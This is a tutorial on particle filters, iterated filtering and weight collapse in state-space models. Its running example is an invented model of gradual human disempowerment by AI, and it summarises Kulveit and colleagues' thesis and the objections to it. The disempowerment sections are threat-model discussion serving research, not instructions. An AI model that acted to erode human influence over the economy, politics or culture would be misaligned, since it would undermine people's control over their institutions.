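# Particle filters and iterated filtering for nonlinear models with few observations

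## State-space models and the question of human disempowerment

A state-space model is a statistical model of something that changes partly at random and cannot be observed directly. It combines a hidden state that moves from one date to the next with a series of noisy measurements of that state. Statisticians also call it a partially observed Markov process. Ecologists fit such models to animal counts, and epidemiologists fit them to case reports. Particle filters estimate the hidden state by simulating many copies of it and giving the most weight to the copies that best predict the data. Iterated filtering and particle Markov chain Monte Carlo (particle MCMC) build on particle filters to estimate the model's fixed parameters as well.

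Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence could slowly strip people of influence over the economy, the state and culture, and that a loss in one of these would contribute to losses in the others. This claim describes a hidden, interlinked and partly random system that is poorly measured, so a state-space model is a natural way to express it. It is much harder to say whether a few years or decades of annual figures would be enough to estimate such a model, and the answer depends on how the fitting works.

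### Fish in a lake

A state-space model can describe the number of fish in a lake, an example similar to one in *A guide to state-space modeling of ecological time series* (Auger-Méthé, Newman and colleagues, 2020). The true number of fish each year is the hidden state. Once a year a crew nets a sample and estimates the number in the whole lake, and that estimate is the measurement. Births and deaths change the number of fish from year to year, and the unpredictable part of that change is process noise. The crew's estimate also differs from the true number because nets miss fish, and that error is observation noise. A parameter is an unknown number in the model that, unlike the state, stays fixed from year to year, such as the average yearly growth rate or the typical size of the crew's error.

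A bad winter leaves fewer fish to breed, so its effect carries over into later years, whereas a bad survey distorts one figure without affecting the fish. This difference lets a model tell the two kinds of noise apart, at least in principle, and ignoring it can lead to false findings. Auger-Méthé and colleagues cite work by Louca and Doebeli on detecting cycles in ecological series, in which simpler tests found nonexistent cycles up to 79% of the time, while the state-space model generally kept to the intended error rate of 5%.

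### Three parts and one integral

Three probability distributions completely specify a state-space model. *Informing policy via dynamic models* (Wheeler, Rosengart and colleagues, 2023), a study of cholera in Haiti, gives them in general form. Here xₙ is the hidden state at the time of measurement n, yₙ is the measurement, and θ stands for all the parameters.

- The initial state, p(x₀; θ), says where the system may start.
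- The transition, p(xₙ | xₙ₋₁; θ), says how the state moves from one measurement time to the next, process noise included.
- The measurement, p(yₙ | xₙ; θ), says what readings a given state tends to produce, observation noise included.

With N measurements, the joint density of a whole hidden path and a whole set of data is the product of these pieces:

p(x₀, …, x_N, y₁, …, y_N; θ) = p(x₀; θ) × ∏ₙ p(xₙ | xₙ₋₁; θ) p(yₙ | xₙ; θ), with n running from 1 to N.

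The product takes this simple form because of two assumptions. The first is the Markov property, which means that once this year's stock is known, earlier years add nothing to the forecast for next year. The second is that the measurements are independent of one another given the states. A crew that undercounts ten years in a row violates the second assumption, unless the model has a parameter for that bias.

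Nobody observes the path, only the data. The likelihood, meaning the probability (or density) of the observed data under given parameter values, therefore has to take in every path that the hidden state could have followed:

L(θ) = ∫ p(x₀, …, x_N, y₁, …, y_N; θ) dx₀ … dx_N.

The integral weights each path by how plausible it is under the model and how well it fits the readings. A set of parameter values has a high likelihood if many plausible paths pass close to the data. Integrating out the states leaves a function of the parameters alone. Searching for the best path and parameters together would avoid the integral, but Auger-Méthé and colleagues point out that the number of states to estimate then grows with the number of observations, which makes it hard to secure the usual guarantee that estimates improve with more data.

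The integral is difficult because of its size. For twenty annual surveys of a single fish stock, it is over twenty-one numbers, one for the starting stock and one for each year after it. Auger-Méthé and colleagues describe the many tools for fitting state-space models as essentially different ways of solving this problem.

### Where the Kalman filter works, and where it stops

For one class of models the integral has an exact answer that a pocket calculator could produce. Suppose that the state and the measurement both follow linear equations with normally distributed (Gaussian) noise:

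xₙ = βxₙ₋₁ + process noise with variance σ²,

yₙ = αxₙ + observation noise with variance τ².

The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960 and which helped the Apollo mission correct its course to the moon, goes through the data one measurement at a time. It carries only a mean m and a variance P for the current state. At each step it does the following:

1. It predicts the next state. The mean becomes βm and the variance becomes β²P + σ².
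2. It predicts the next reading, which is normal with mean α times the predicted state and variance α² times the predicted variance, plus τ².
3. It compares the actual reading with that prediction and moves the estimate part of the way towards the reading. The move is larger if the state was uncertain and smaller if the measurement is poor.

Suppose that last year's estimate for the lake was 1,000 fish with a standard deviation of 60, that α and β both equal 1, and that process noise has a standard deviation of 80. The predicted stock is then 1,000, with a variance of 3,600 + 6,400 = 10,000, or a standard deviation of 100. The crew reports 1,200, and the error in that reading also has a standard deviation of 100. Because the prediction and the reading are equally uncertain, they get equal weight, and the new estimate is 1,100 with a standard deviation of about 71. The second step also gives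 the likelihood. The predicted distribution for the reading has a mean of 1,000 and a variance of 20,000, and its density at 1,200 is about 0.001. Multiplying the corresponding densities for all the years gives L(θ) exactly. An analyst can then repeat the run with other values of α, β, σ and τ to find which make the data most probable.

This works because a normal quantity stays normal when it is multiplied by a constant, when normal noise is added, and when its distribution is updated with a linear measurement that has normal error. Its mean and variance therefore describe it completely at every step, and the big integral splits into a sequence of small ones with known solutions.

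Nonlinear models break the chain. In a model of North American ducks that Auger-Méthé and colleagues take from Jamieson and Brooks, crowding slows growth:

xₙ = xₙ₋₁ exp(β₀ + β₁xₙ₋₁ + process noise), with β₁ zero or negative.

This equation turns a normal distribution into a lopsided one that a mean and a variance no longer describe, and after a few years no formula describes it. Taking logarithms doesn't help here, though it does for the closely related Gompertz model, in which growth depends on the logarithm of the population. Auger-Méthé and colleagues suspect that this convenience may explain some of the Gompertz model's popularity, but it is a poor reason to believe that the model describes a duck population.

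Several approximations avoid simulation. Extended and unscented versions of the Kalman filter handle some mildly nonlinear cases. The Laplace approximation replaces the distribution of the hidden states with a normal one around its peak, which is fast but assumes a single smooth peak. Another approach divides the state space into cells and tracks the probability of each. This works well for one or two state variables, but three variables at 1,000 cells each already require storing a billion values. Simulation is the most general method. A program that can draw random paths from the transition can average over them, whatever shape the distributions take, but this requires more computing and leaves some random error in the answer.

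### The disempowerment thesis

In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe gradual disempowerment as the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation in them. This could happen without any machine rebelling or conspiring. They argue that these systems have stayed roughly in line with human interests because they could not run without people. Voting and consumer choice give people some explicit control, but much of the protection is implicit, since the need for workers creates an incentive to keep people alive and able to work. If AI does the same jobs better or more cheaply, that incentive weakens. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for instance, has little incentive to represent its citizens. Decision-makers who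 resist replacing people eventually lose their place to others who are willing to do so.

The thesis also depends on links between the three systems. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may not be able to use the state to protect their economic position, or culture to steer the state, because firms that profit from replacing people will spend part of the profit on influencing policy and public opinion, and so gain more economic power. They conclude that the process could become effectively irreversible and could plausibly end in human extinction or something close to it.

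There are serious objections to the gradual disempowerment argument. In *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, Raymond D (2025), a co-author of the original work, lists the most prominent ones and asks for better versions of them. The objections are that aligned AI might help people solve the problem, that people have every incentive to solve it anyway, that the technology might favour coordination among citizens over oppression by governments, and that total wealth might grow faster than the human share of it shrinks. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the assumption, common to several gradual scenarios, that AI progress continues without interruption.

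Even those who accept the thesis disagree about how the systems connect. *Memetic Capture* (2026) starts with culture, arguing that distorted culture distorts politics, which produces bad economic regulation, which speeds up AI adoption and distorts culture further. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that human agency decays in all three systems at once, and that attempts to correct one system through another fail because the correcting system is compromised too. Both accounts are verbal, and verbal arguments cannot establish which link is strongest. If culture is the main driver, protecting jobs first would be a mistake. If the link from the economy to politics is weak, democratic government might survive a large fall in the value of human labour.

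Numerical estimates would help in studying human disempowerment, especially estimates of coupling strengths, the parameters that measure how much a change in one part of a system affects another. Correlations would not be enough, because past associations are a poor guide to the effects of an intervention, which may change the pattern that produced them. Wheeler and colleagues cite this warning, known in economics as the Lucas critique. Predicting the effects of a tax or a voting reform therefore requires a model of the mechanism. Raymond D also asks for formal models, and puts measuring and forecasting indicators at the top of a personal wish list. Some published formal models already cover parts of the disempowerment process, among them RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, the three-variable system in *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*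 (2026) and the partly calibrated dependency model in *The enrichment paradox* (2026).

### A running example

The following model is an illustration made for this text. It comes from no published study, and it is deliberately small.

Let hᵢ be the degree of human influence in domain i, where i stands for the economy, politics or culture. It runs from 0 (what people want and do makes no difference to outcomes) to 1 (it decides them). Because a quantity with such limits is awkward to add to and subtract from, the model works with its log-odds, zᵢ = log[hᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)], which can take any value. An influence of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and an influence of 0.8 has log-odds of about 1.39. Each year the log-odds change as follows:

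zᵢ(t+1) = zᵢ(t) − bᵢA(t) + Σⱼ cᵢⱼ [hⱼ(t) − hⱼ(0)] + σᵢ × noise,

where the sum covers the two domains j other than i, and the noise is standard normal. A(t) is the level of AI adoption in year t, which the model takes as known. The parameter bᵢ says how hard adoption pushes down human influence in domain i directly. The coupling strength cᵢⱼ says how much a change in domain j since the start moves domain i. Once a year an analyst obtains a measurement of each domain, equal to zᵢ(t) plus observation noise with standard deviation τᵢ.

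Suppose that influence in the economy has fallen from 0.80 to 0.70, influence in politics is still 0.80, and the coupling from the economy to politics is 2. The economic loss then lowers the log-odds of political influence by 2 × 0.10 = 0.2 over a year, which reduces political influence to about 0.77. The decline continues for as long as the economic loss does. If economic influence stays at 0.70 and every other term is zero, political influence will be just under 0.60 after five years. At the start, all the coupling terms are zero because nothing has moved from its initial value, so only adoption and noise can start a change.

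In this model, many of the disagreements above are about the signs and sizes of parameters. Positive couplings in both directions give the spiral that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A negative coupling from the economy to politics represents the hopeful case, in which people who lose economic ground respond by tightening their hold on government. If AI helps citizens organise, b for politics is negative. The claim in *Memetic Capture* corresponds roughly to a large b for culture and strong couplings from culture to politics and from politics to the economy. The model leaves out the last step of that claim, from weak regulation to faster adoption, because adoption is an external input. An interruption in AI progress would appear as a flat or falling A(t).

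The adoption series is somewhat suspect because adoption figures do not separate uses that empower people from uses that disempower them, as the forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out. Programmers who hand all their coding to AI may have lost control of their work, or they may be getting more of what they want done. The model has to account for that difference through b, which is crude because b is a single fixed number for each domain.

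The model is a state-space model. Its state is the three log-odds, its transition is the equation above, and its measurement rule is the yearly reading with its error. The three starting values are fixed but unknown, so they count as parameters. All the noise is normal and the readings are linear in the state, but the Kalman filter is no longer exact because the couplings act through hⱼ, an S-shaped function of zⱼ. Over twenty years, the likelihood is an integral over sixty hidden values.

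| Unknown | What it describes | How many |
|---|---|---|
| bᵢ | direct effect of AI adoption on each domain | 3 |
| cᵢⱼ | coupling strength from each domain to each other domain | 6 |
| σᵢ | size of the process noise | 3 |
| τᵢ | size of the observation noise | 3 |
| zᵢ(0) | initial value of each domain | 3 |
| Total | | 18 |

Three readings a year for four years give 12 measurements, fewer than the 18 unknowns. Twenty years give 60, or a little over three for each unknown. That ratio alone doesn't show whether there are enough measurements to estimate the six couplings, because successive readings of a slow-moving system largely repeat one another.

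## How a particle filter estimates hidden states and the likelihood

A particle filter represents the hidden state with a large sample of possible states, which can work even when a mean and a variance are not enough to describe it. The filter revises the sample each time a measurement arrives. Each member of the sample, called a particle, is a simulated copy of the hidden state, with a weight that depends on how well it predicts the latest measurement.

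Gordon, Salmond and Smith (1993) introduced the bootstrap filter, the version of the particle filter that most later work builds on, in *Novel approach to nonlinear/non-Gaussian Bayesian state estimation*. Two of the three worked for Britain's Defence Research Agency, and one of their test problems was tracking a moving target from its bearing alone. Johansen (2024), in *The Bootstrap (Particle) Filter*, cites similar work by others, including a 1992 paper by Stewart and McCarty that had essentially the same idea but didn't spell out the algorithm, and technical reports by Pierre Del Moral and co-authors from 1992 and 1993. By September 2023, the bootstrap paper had about 11,000 citations on Google Scholar, compared with 46 for the Stewart and McCarty paper.

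### The bootstrap filter

The analyst first picks values for the parameters θ and a number of particles J, then draws J starting states from p(x₀; θ). For each measurement in turn, the filter does three things:

1. **Simulate.** It runs every particle forward to the time of the next measurement, with fresh process noise for each one.
2. **Weight.** It computes the measurement density p(yₙ | xₙ; θ) for each particle, which is high if the reading is one that this state would tend to produce. Dividing each density by the total gives weights that sum to 1.
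3. **Resample.** It draws J particles from the set, with replacement, each with a probability equal to its weight. Particles that predicted the reading well tend to get several copies and the others tend to disappear. All the survivors start the next round with equal weight.

Copies of the same particle do not stay identical, because process noise separates them in the next round.

For the lake, the particles would be a thousand or so possible fish stocks. A survey figure of 1,200 gives more weight to the larger ones, and the weighted particles reproduce the Kalman filter's estimate of about 1,100, apart from some random error. Switching to the duck model requires changing only one line of the simulation.

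The procedure never evaluates the transition density p(xₙ | xₙ₋₁; θ). It only draws from it. Fearnhead and Sherlock (2025), in *MCMC for State Space Models*, show why this is legitimate by starting from a more general filter, which may move its particles according to any convenient distribution q. Each particle then needs the weight

p(yₙ | xₙ; θ) × p(xₙ | xₙ₋₁; θ) / q(xₙ | xₙ₋₁),

where the fraction corrects for having moved the particles by the wrong rule. The bootstrap filter moves them by the model's own rule, so q equals the transition density, the fraction is 1 and only the measurement density remains.

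Many models are easy to simulate but almost impossible to write down as a density. Suppose that fish are born and die day by day, at rates that depend on crowding and temperature. A short program can simulate a year of this, but the probability that 1,000 fish become exactly 1,100 a year later is a sum over every possible sequence of births and deaths, which is impractical to compute. The particle filter of Gordon and colleagues avoids this calculation. It requires only that the analyst can draw starting states and process noise, and has a formula for the measurement density.

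### One step by hand

Suppose four particles have just moved to −1, 0, 1 and 2. The measurement is 1, and its error is normal with a standard deviation of 1.

| Particle | Distance from the reading | Measurement density | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0.054 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.242 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.399 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.242 | 0.26 |

Each weight is a density divided by the sum of the densities, 0.937. (The rounded weights add up to 1.01.) The average of the particles was 0.5 before the measurement. The weighted average is 0.88, so the estimate of the hidden state has moved most of the way to the reading.

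The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted particles that would give estimates as precise as those from this unequally weighted set. The usual formula is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here gives about 3.1. The result would be 4 if all four weights were equal and 1 if a single particle had all the weight.

The average of the four densities, 0.937 / 4 ≈ 0.234, estimates the probability density of the reading given the earlier readings. That density is the step's contribution to the likelihood.

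Resampling then draws four new particles. The particle at 1 gets 1.7 copies on average and the one at −1 gets 0.23, so the latter disappears about 79% of the time. These draws add randomness, so many programs resample only when necessary. *Bayesian Optimization of Noisy Log-Likelihoods Evaluated by Particle Filters* (Kitagawa, 2026) describes a scheme that multiplies each particle's existing weight by its new density at every measurement and resamples only if the effective sample size falls below a threshold. Kitagawa's *Maximum Likelihood and Bayesian Estimation for State-Space Models Using the Non-Gaussian Filter* (2026) compares this scheme with resampling at every step and finds that the scheme gives slightly less random error in the likelihood.

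### How well it tracks a hidden state

After each weighting step, the particles approximate the distribution of the current state given all the measurements so far. The analyst can then estimate the probability that the state meets some condition by adding up the weights of the particles that meet it. In the disempowerment model, the probability that human influence over politics has fallen below 0.5 is the total weight of the particles whose political log-odds are below zero.

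Gordon and colleagues tested the bootstrap filter on an artificial series that is hard for methods built on a normal distribution. The state follows a strongly nonlinear equation, and the measurement depends on the state's square, so states of 10 and −10 cannot be distinguished from a single reading. The correct distribution of the state often has two peaks. Over 50 time steps, the extended Kalman filter's 95% range contained the true state only about 30% of the time. The bootstrap filter, with 500 particles, stayed close to the true state at most steps, and using more particles gave indistinguishable results.

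They attributed this success with so few particles partly to the large process noise, which kept the copies well spread. The tracking problem was harder because at some moments only a small part of the predicted range was compatible with the reading, so most of the particles were wasted. Even with 4,000 particles, they had to add artificial jitter to the copies and make other repairs. They warn that without process noise, the whole set may rapidly collapse to a single value.

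### Estimating the likelihood without bias

The likelihood L(θ) is an integral over every path that the hidden state could have taken. Simulating many complete paths and averaging the density of the data along each one estimates it poorly, as Stocks (2018) explains in *Iterated filtering methods for Markov process epidemic models*. The paths are simulated without using the data, so almost all of them drift away from it, and the few that stay close determine the average. The problem gets worse as the series gets longer.

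A particle filter avoids this by splitting the likelihood into one factor per measurement, each conditional on the earlier ones:

L(θ) = ∏ₙ p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁; θ).

Resampling keeps the particles close to the data up to measurement n − 1, so their average density for the next reading is a reasonable estimate of the next factor. The estimate of the whole likelihood is the product of these averages:

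L̂(θ) = ∏ₙ (1/J) Σⱼ p(yₙ | xₙʲ; θ),

where xₙʲ is particle j just before weighting. (If the filter has skipped a resampling step, a weighted average takes the place of the simple one.)

This estimate is unbiased, so the average of L̂ over many independent runs approaches L, even if each run uses only four particles. This is surprising because resampling makes the particles depend on one another and each step builds on the errors of the last. A series of two measurements shows why the estimate is unbiased. Suppose the particles at the first measurement are x¹ to xᴶ and their densities are g¹ to gᴶ, with sum G.

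1. The first average is G / J.
2. A resampled particle is a copy of xʲ with probability gʲ / G. Once it has moved, the expected density of the second reading is p(y₂ | x₁ = xʲ).
3. The expected value of the second average is therefore Σⱼ gʲ p(y₂ | x₁ = xʲ) / G.
4. In the product of the two averages G cancels, leaving (1/J) Σⱼ gʲ p(y₂ | x₁ = xʲ).

Each term in the last sum is the density of both readings given one first-round particle. Those particles are independent draws from the model, so the expected value of the sum is the density of both readings under the model, which is the likelihood. In a longer series, the same cancellation repeats from the last measurement back to the first. Fearnhead and Sherlock give a general proof. Particle MCMC relies on the likelihood estimate being unbiased in this way.

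### Why the logarithm comes out too low

Likelihoods of long series are tiny numbers, so analysts work with their logarithms. The logarithm of an unbiased likelihood estimate is too low on average, because an underestimate lowers the logarithm more than an equally large overestimate raises it. For example, if one run returns half the true likelihood and another returns one and a half times the true value, their average is exactly right, but their logarithms are off by −0.69 and +0.41, an average error of −0.14. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality.

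*A Lognormal Central Limit Theorem for Particle Approximations of Normalizing Constants* (2013) proves that, under certain conditions, the error in the log-likelihood estimate becomes normally distributed as the number of measurements N and the number of particles J grow in proportion. The variance of this error approaches vN / J, where v is a constant that depends on the model and the parameter values. Because the likelihood estimate is unbiased, the bias in its logarithm must approach minus half this variance, or −vN / 2J.

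Kitagawa checked this on a simple linear model, for which the Kalman filter gives the exact answer. Adding half the estimated variance to the average of 100 runs removed almost all of the bias.

Fearnhead and Sherlock measured the variance for a model of how the volatility of asset prices changes over time. They ran the filter repeatedly at the true parameter values, with these results:

| Particles | Variance of the log estimate, 400 measurements | Variance of the log estimate, 200 measurements |
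|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Halving the length of the series roughly halves the variance, and so does doubling the number of particles. The advice for particle MCMC is to use enough particles to bring the variance close to 1. If the same proportions held for a series of 20 measurements, 1,000 particles would reduce the variance to about 0.01. But the constant v differs between models, and a single measurement that few particles can explain may raise the variance far more than this rule implies.

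The lake survey's figure of 1,200 is moderately surprising. With 1,000 particles, it reduces the effective sample size to about 445, and the filter's estimate of the probability density of that year's reading is typically off by 3% or 4%.

Each log-likelihood estimate from a particle filter tends to be too low, but searching for the best parameter values can reverse this bias. The highest of many noisy estimates is probably one that noise pushed up. In one of Kitagawa's experiments, a program ran a filter with 1,000 particles at about 1,000 values of one parameter and kept the highest log-likelihood. On a series of 500 measurements, the average result was −744.3, while the exact maximum is −747.9.

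### Looking ahead with the auxiliary particle filter

The bootstrap filter moves its particles before using the new measurement. In *Filtering via Simulation* (1999), Pitt and Shephard described these moves as blind and proposed the auxiliary particle filter, which uses the new measurement to choose which particles to move.

Suppose four equally weighted particles are at −1, 0, 1 and 2, the state stays where it is on average, and the next reading is 3, with an error standard deviation of 1. The bootstrap filter would move all four particles. The auxiliary filter first calculates how well each particle's expected position predicts the reading, which gives first-stage weights of less than 0.001, 0.01, 0.18 and 0.81. The filter then draws particles with those probabilities and moves only those it drew, so about four in five moves start from 2.

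The filter has already used the reading once, so to avoid counting it twice, it gives each moved particle a second-stage weight equal to the density of the reading at the particle's actual position divided by the density at its expected position. A particle that starts at 2 and lands at 2.5 gets a weight of about 1.45. These weights usually vary less than the bootstrap filter's, so the effective sample size is larger.

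Pitt and Shephard compared the two filters on a simulated ship-tracking problem with ten time steps, using 4,000 and 8,000 particles. The auxiliary filter was typically more precise, and the gap narrowed when both filters made more draws at each step.

Johansen and Doucet (2008), in *A Note on Auxiliary Particle Filters*, found that the refinement can make estimates worse, because a single expected position can be a poor summary of where a particle may go. In the example above, a particle that jumped from −1 to 3 would get a second-stage weight of about 3,000 and count for as much as two thousand ordinary particles. Such jumps can make the variance very large or even infinite. They recommend a first-stage forecast that is more spread out than the true one, so that the weights have an upper limit.

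They also show that a perfect forecast does not guarantee an improvement. In a model with two states and two possible readings, the ordinary filter has the smaller error for some parameter values, because choosing particles to suit the next measurement may leave a worse set for later measurements. They still expect the auxiliary filter to do better in most cases.

The disempowerment model suits the auxiliary filter unusually well. Its couplings are nonlinear, but each domain's next log-odds value is a known function of the current state plus normal noise, and the reading adds normal error to that value. Given a particle's current position, the next reading for domain i is therefore normal, with variance σᵢ² + τᵢ². This means the first-stage forecast can be exact, and the filter can draw the new state from a normal distribution that already takes account of the reading. Pitt and Shephard show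 that in models of this kind all the second-stage weights are equal. Replacing the yearly equation with a detailed simulation of firms and voters would remove this advantage, because the forecast would no longer have a formula. The bootstrap filter, which Fearnhead and Sherlock describe as the most commonly used form of the particle filter, would still run.

For a small model, dividing the state space into a grid of cells avoids random error altogether. Kitagawa argues that faster computers have made this practical for models with up to about four state variables. Grid methods give a smooth likelihood that ordinary optimisers can handle. In a radar-tracking example with four state variables, a grid of 6.25 million cells took about 260 seconds, while a filter with a million particles took 49 seconds and still gave a visibly irregular likelihood. The disempowerment model has three state variables,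 which is within the range Kitagawa considers practical.

### Monte Carlo error and statistical uncertainty

Everything so far concerns Monte Carlo error, which comes from using finitely many simulations and shrinks as the number of particles grows. Statistical uncertainty comes from having limited data, and more computing does not reduce it. For example, the Kalman filter calculates the likelihood exactly and so has no Monte Carlo error, but a growth rate estimated from twenty surveys of a lake is still uncertain.

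One of Kitagawa's experiments contains both kinds of error. The data are 100 measurements from a close relative of the test series of Gordon and colleagues, generated with an observation noise variance of 10. Kitagawa then treated that variance as unknown and estimated it by maximum likelihood, running the particle filter ten times with different random numbers at each size. With 1,000 particles, the ten estimates had a standard deviation of 0.60. With a million particles it was 0.07. (The average of the million-particle runs was 10.9, a little below the grid method's answer, for no obvious reason.)

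The grid method, which has no random error, estimates the measurement-error variance at 11.24, which is 1.24 above the true value of 10. More particles would not close this gap, because it comes from the particular 100 measurements used. The gap is unremarkable, since even an analyst who knew every hidden state, and so every measurement error, would estimate the variance with a standard error of about 1.4. With 1,000 particles, the Monte Carlo error was already less than half that standard error, and each likelihood evaluation took 0.03 seconds.

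Monte Carlo error and statistical uncertainty are easy to confuse because both appear as a spread of estimates. In the same paper, Kitagawa reports a 95% "confidence interval" of about 0.0104 to 0.0141 for a process noise variance, using a million particles and a series of 500 measurements. That interval describes how much the estimate varies between random seeds on one fixed set of data, not how well 500 measurements determine the parameter.

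Kitagawa's exact likelihoods for a very similar model suggest that the data determine the process noise variance only loosely. The log-likelihood is −748.72 at a variance of 0.010, −748.66 at 0.015 and −750.01 at 0.025. By the usual rule, a 95% confidence interval includes every value whose log-likelihood is within about 1.9 of the maximum, so it includes 0.025, which is roughly twice the best estimate.

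Those figures also show why Monte Carlo error can be troublesome even in a simple model. The exact log-likelihood changes by only 0.06 between 0.010 and 0.015, while the particle estimates in that range had standard deviations of about 0.2 even in the largest runs, so the noise hides the peak. When a likelihood is flat because the data contain little information about the parameter, more particles are needed to locate the maximum, which is also a less precise estimate of the parameter.

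With short annual series, removing most of the Monte Carlo error usually takes little computing time. Running the disempowerment model for twenty years with 10,000 particles means simulating 200,000 years, each requiring a few lines of arithmetic. An analyst can repeat the run with new random numbers to see how much the log-likelihood varies, and add particles until the variation is negligible. Fitting 18 unknowns means doing this at many parameter values, which adds only computing time.

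Statistical uncertainty is much harder to reduce because reducing it requires more information. Even if the analyst knew the true level of human influence in every year, twenty readings from a single domain would leave a standard error of about 32% on the variance of the measurement error. With four readings, it would be about 71%.

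## Why particle weights collapse as the number of measurements grows

A particle filter needs little computation to follow the disempowerment model because it has to match only three readings a year. *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (Carrassi, Bocquet and colleagues, 2017) describes weather forecasting systems with about ten million observations and a billion state variables, which forecasters typically have three to six hours to combine. With so much data arriving at once, a standard particle filter suffers weight collapse, in which one particle receives almost all the weight. Resampling then fills the set with copies of that particle, so the filter's estimate depends on a single simulated state.

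Particle weights collapse mainly when there are many measurements at the same time step. A long series is much less of a problem, because Monte Carlo error grows only roughly in proportion to the number of years, while extra readings within a year can multiply the number of particles needed.

### How small differences multiply

Suppose the state has d components and the analyst measures each once, with independent errors. The joint density of the readings given a particle is the product of d densities, so the logarithm of the particle's weight is a sum of d terms. If the components are independent, the variance of that sum grows in proportion to d, so its standard deviation grows in proportion to √d.

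In a standard test case, each component of the particles is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the measurement error also has variance 1. A reading y then has variance 2, so a typical reading has y² = 2. It adds −(y − x)²/2 to the log-weight of a particle at x, apart from a constant. Across the particles, this contribution has variance (1 + 2y²)/2 = 2.5, so with d readings the log-weights have a standard deviation of about 1.6√d.

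A particle whose log-weight is one standard deviation above the average has about five times the weight of an average particle with one component, and about seven million times with 100. In a large set, the best particles are several standard deviations above the average, so they outweigh an average particle by even more.

The same case shows how fast the effective sample size falls. In a large set, the effective fraction (the effective sample size divided by the number of particles) is the square of the average weight divided by the average squared weight. For one reading:

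- the average of exp(−(y − x)²/2) over the particles is exp(−y²/4) / √2;
- the average of its square is exp(−y²/3) / √3;
- the effective fraction is therefore (√3 / 2) × exp(−y²/6), or about 0.62 when y² = 2.

The components are independent, so the fraction for d readings is 0.62ᵈ. It is 24% for three readings, 0.8% for ten and about 2 × 10⁻²¹ for a hundred. The effective sample size cannot be less than 1, so the last figure means only that the weights will collapse with any practical number of particles.

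### Why more particles barely help

Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008) simulated this case for a single update in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*. They used d = 10, 50 and 100 components and n = d^2.5 particles, which gives 316, 17,676 and 100,000. For each combination of d and n, they drew new readings and particles 400 times and recorded the largest weight. The largest weight moved towards 1 as d increased, both when n was fixed and when it increased with d, so 316 times as many particles could not make up for ten times as many components.

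Their theory explains this result. In the Gaussian case, the largest weight converges to 1 if log n / d tends to 0, and in the simulations this ratio falls from 0.58 to 0.20 to 0.12. Setting n to any fixed power of d would eventually fail in the same way, because log n would grow more slowly than d. If log n / d grows without limit, the filter's estimates converge to the right answer, so the boundary between collapse and convergence lies where n grows exponentially with d. Bengtsson and colleagues only outline the argument for collapse in the Gaussian case. Their full proof covers more kinds of model but requires log n to be small compared with the cube root of d.

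They also approximate the combined weight of all the other particles, relative to the best one, as √(2 log n) divided by the standard deviation of the log-weights, where n is the number of particles. For 100,000 particles and 100 components, this is 4.8 / 15.8, or 0.30, so the best particle would have about three-quarters of the total weight.

One proposed remedy is to assume that measurement errors have heavy tails, which penalises distant particles less. Bengtsson and colleagues tried two versions based on the Cauchy distribution, with up to 400 components and 3.2 million particles. The weights still collapsed, but more slowly.

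Resampling more often doesn't solve the problem either. In *How to Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, Surace, Kutschireiter and Pfister (2017) ran a filter with 10,000 particles on a simple linear model and timed how long the effective sample size took to fall to 10. The time shrank roughly in proportion to 1/d and grew only with the logarithm of the number of particles. Resampling only copies existing particles, and the copies need time to spread out. Analysts should therefore check the effective sample size before resampling, because just afterward the formula gives the full number of particles even if they occupy only a few distinct positions.

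### One country or many

The number of components is only a rough guide to the risk of collapse. Snyder and colleagues gave a more general rule in 2008, which Park and Ionides (2017) summarise in *A guided intermediate resampling particle filter for inference on high dimensional systems*. The number of particles required grows exponentially with the variance of the log density of the measurements across the particles. Noisy readings add little to that variance. A typical reading adds about 2.5 when the error's standard deviation equals the spread of the particles, but only about 0.13 when it is three times the spread, so it takes about 19 of the noisier readings to add as much variance as one of the others.

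Several indices of the same quantity also reduce the effective fraction less than indices of separate quantities, because together they act like a single, more precise reading. In the standard case, 99 readings of 99 separate components leave an effective fraction of about 3 × 10⁻²¹. If the 99 readings are instead 33 independent indices for each of three domains, the fraction is about 0.3%, and 10,000 particles have an effective sample size of about 32.

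A model of one country with three annual indices is therefore safe from weight collapse, but a joint model of many countries may not be. The table applies the standard case to three indices per country.

| Countries | Readings per year | Effective fraction | Particles needed for an effective sample size of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 24% | 4,200 |
| 2 | 6 | 6% | 18,000 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.08% | 1.3 million |
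| 10 | 30 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 billion |
| 40 | 120 | 1 × 10⁻²⁵ | 7 × 10²⁷ |

These figures may be too pessimistic for social data, which are often noisier than in the standard case. If process noise in the disempowerment model has a standard deviation of 0.1 and observation noise 0.3, and we ignore the couplings, the effective fraction per reading settles at about 77% after the first few years. Ten countries then need about 2.6 million particles. The auxiliary filter, which looks ahead to the next reading, reduces this to about 300,000. The required number of particles still grows exponentially with the number of countries, but more slowly.

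Park and Ionides call weight collapse a "curse of too much information". Uninformative data make the filter easier to run but the parameters harder to estimate, so a filter that runs well is not evidence that the data are informative enough to estimate the parameters.

A joint filter is necessary only if the countries influence one another. If they don't, the analyst can run a separate filter for each.

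### One surprising or very precise reading

Even a single reading can collapse the weights if it is far from the forecast. In the lake example, the forecast was 1,000 fish, and a report of 1,200 left 1,000 particles with an effective sample size of about 445. A report of 1,700 would have reduced the effective fraction to about 0.025%, so the weights of 1,000 particles would have collapsed. Reaching an effective sample size of 1,000 would then have taken about four million particles.

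A very precise reading has a similar effect even if it isn't surprising. If the crew's error had a standard deviation of one fish, only particles within a few fish of the reading would get much weight. A typical reading would then leave 1,000 particles with an effective sample size of about 9.

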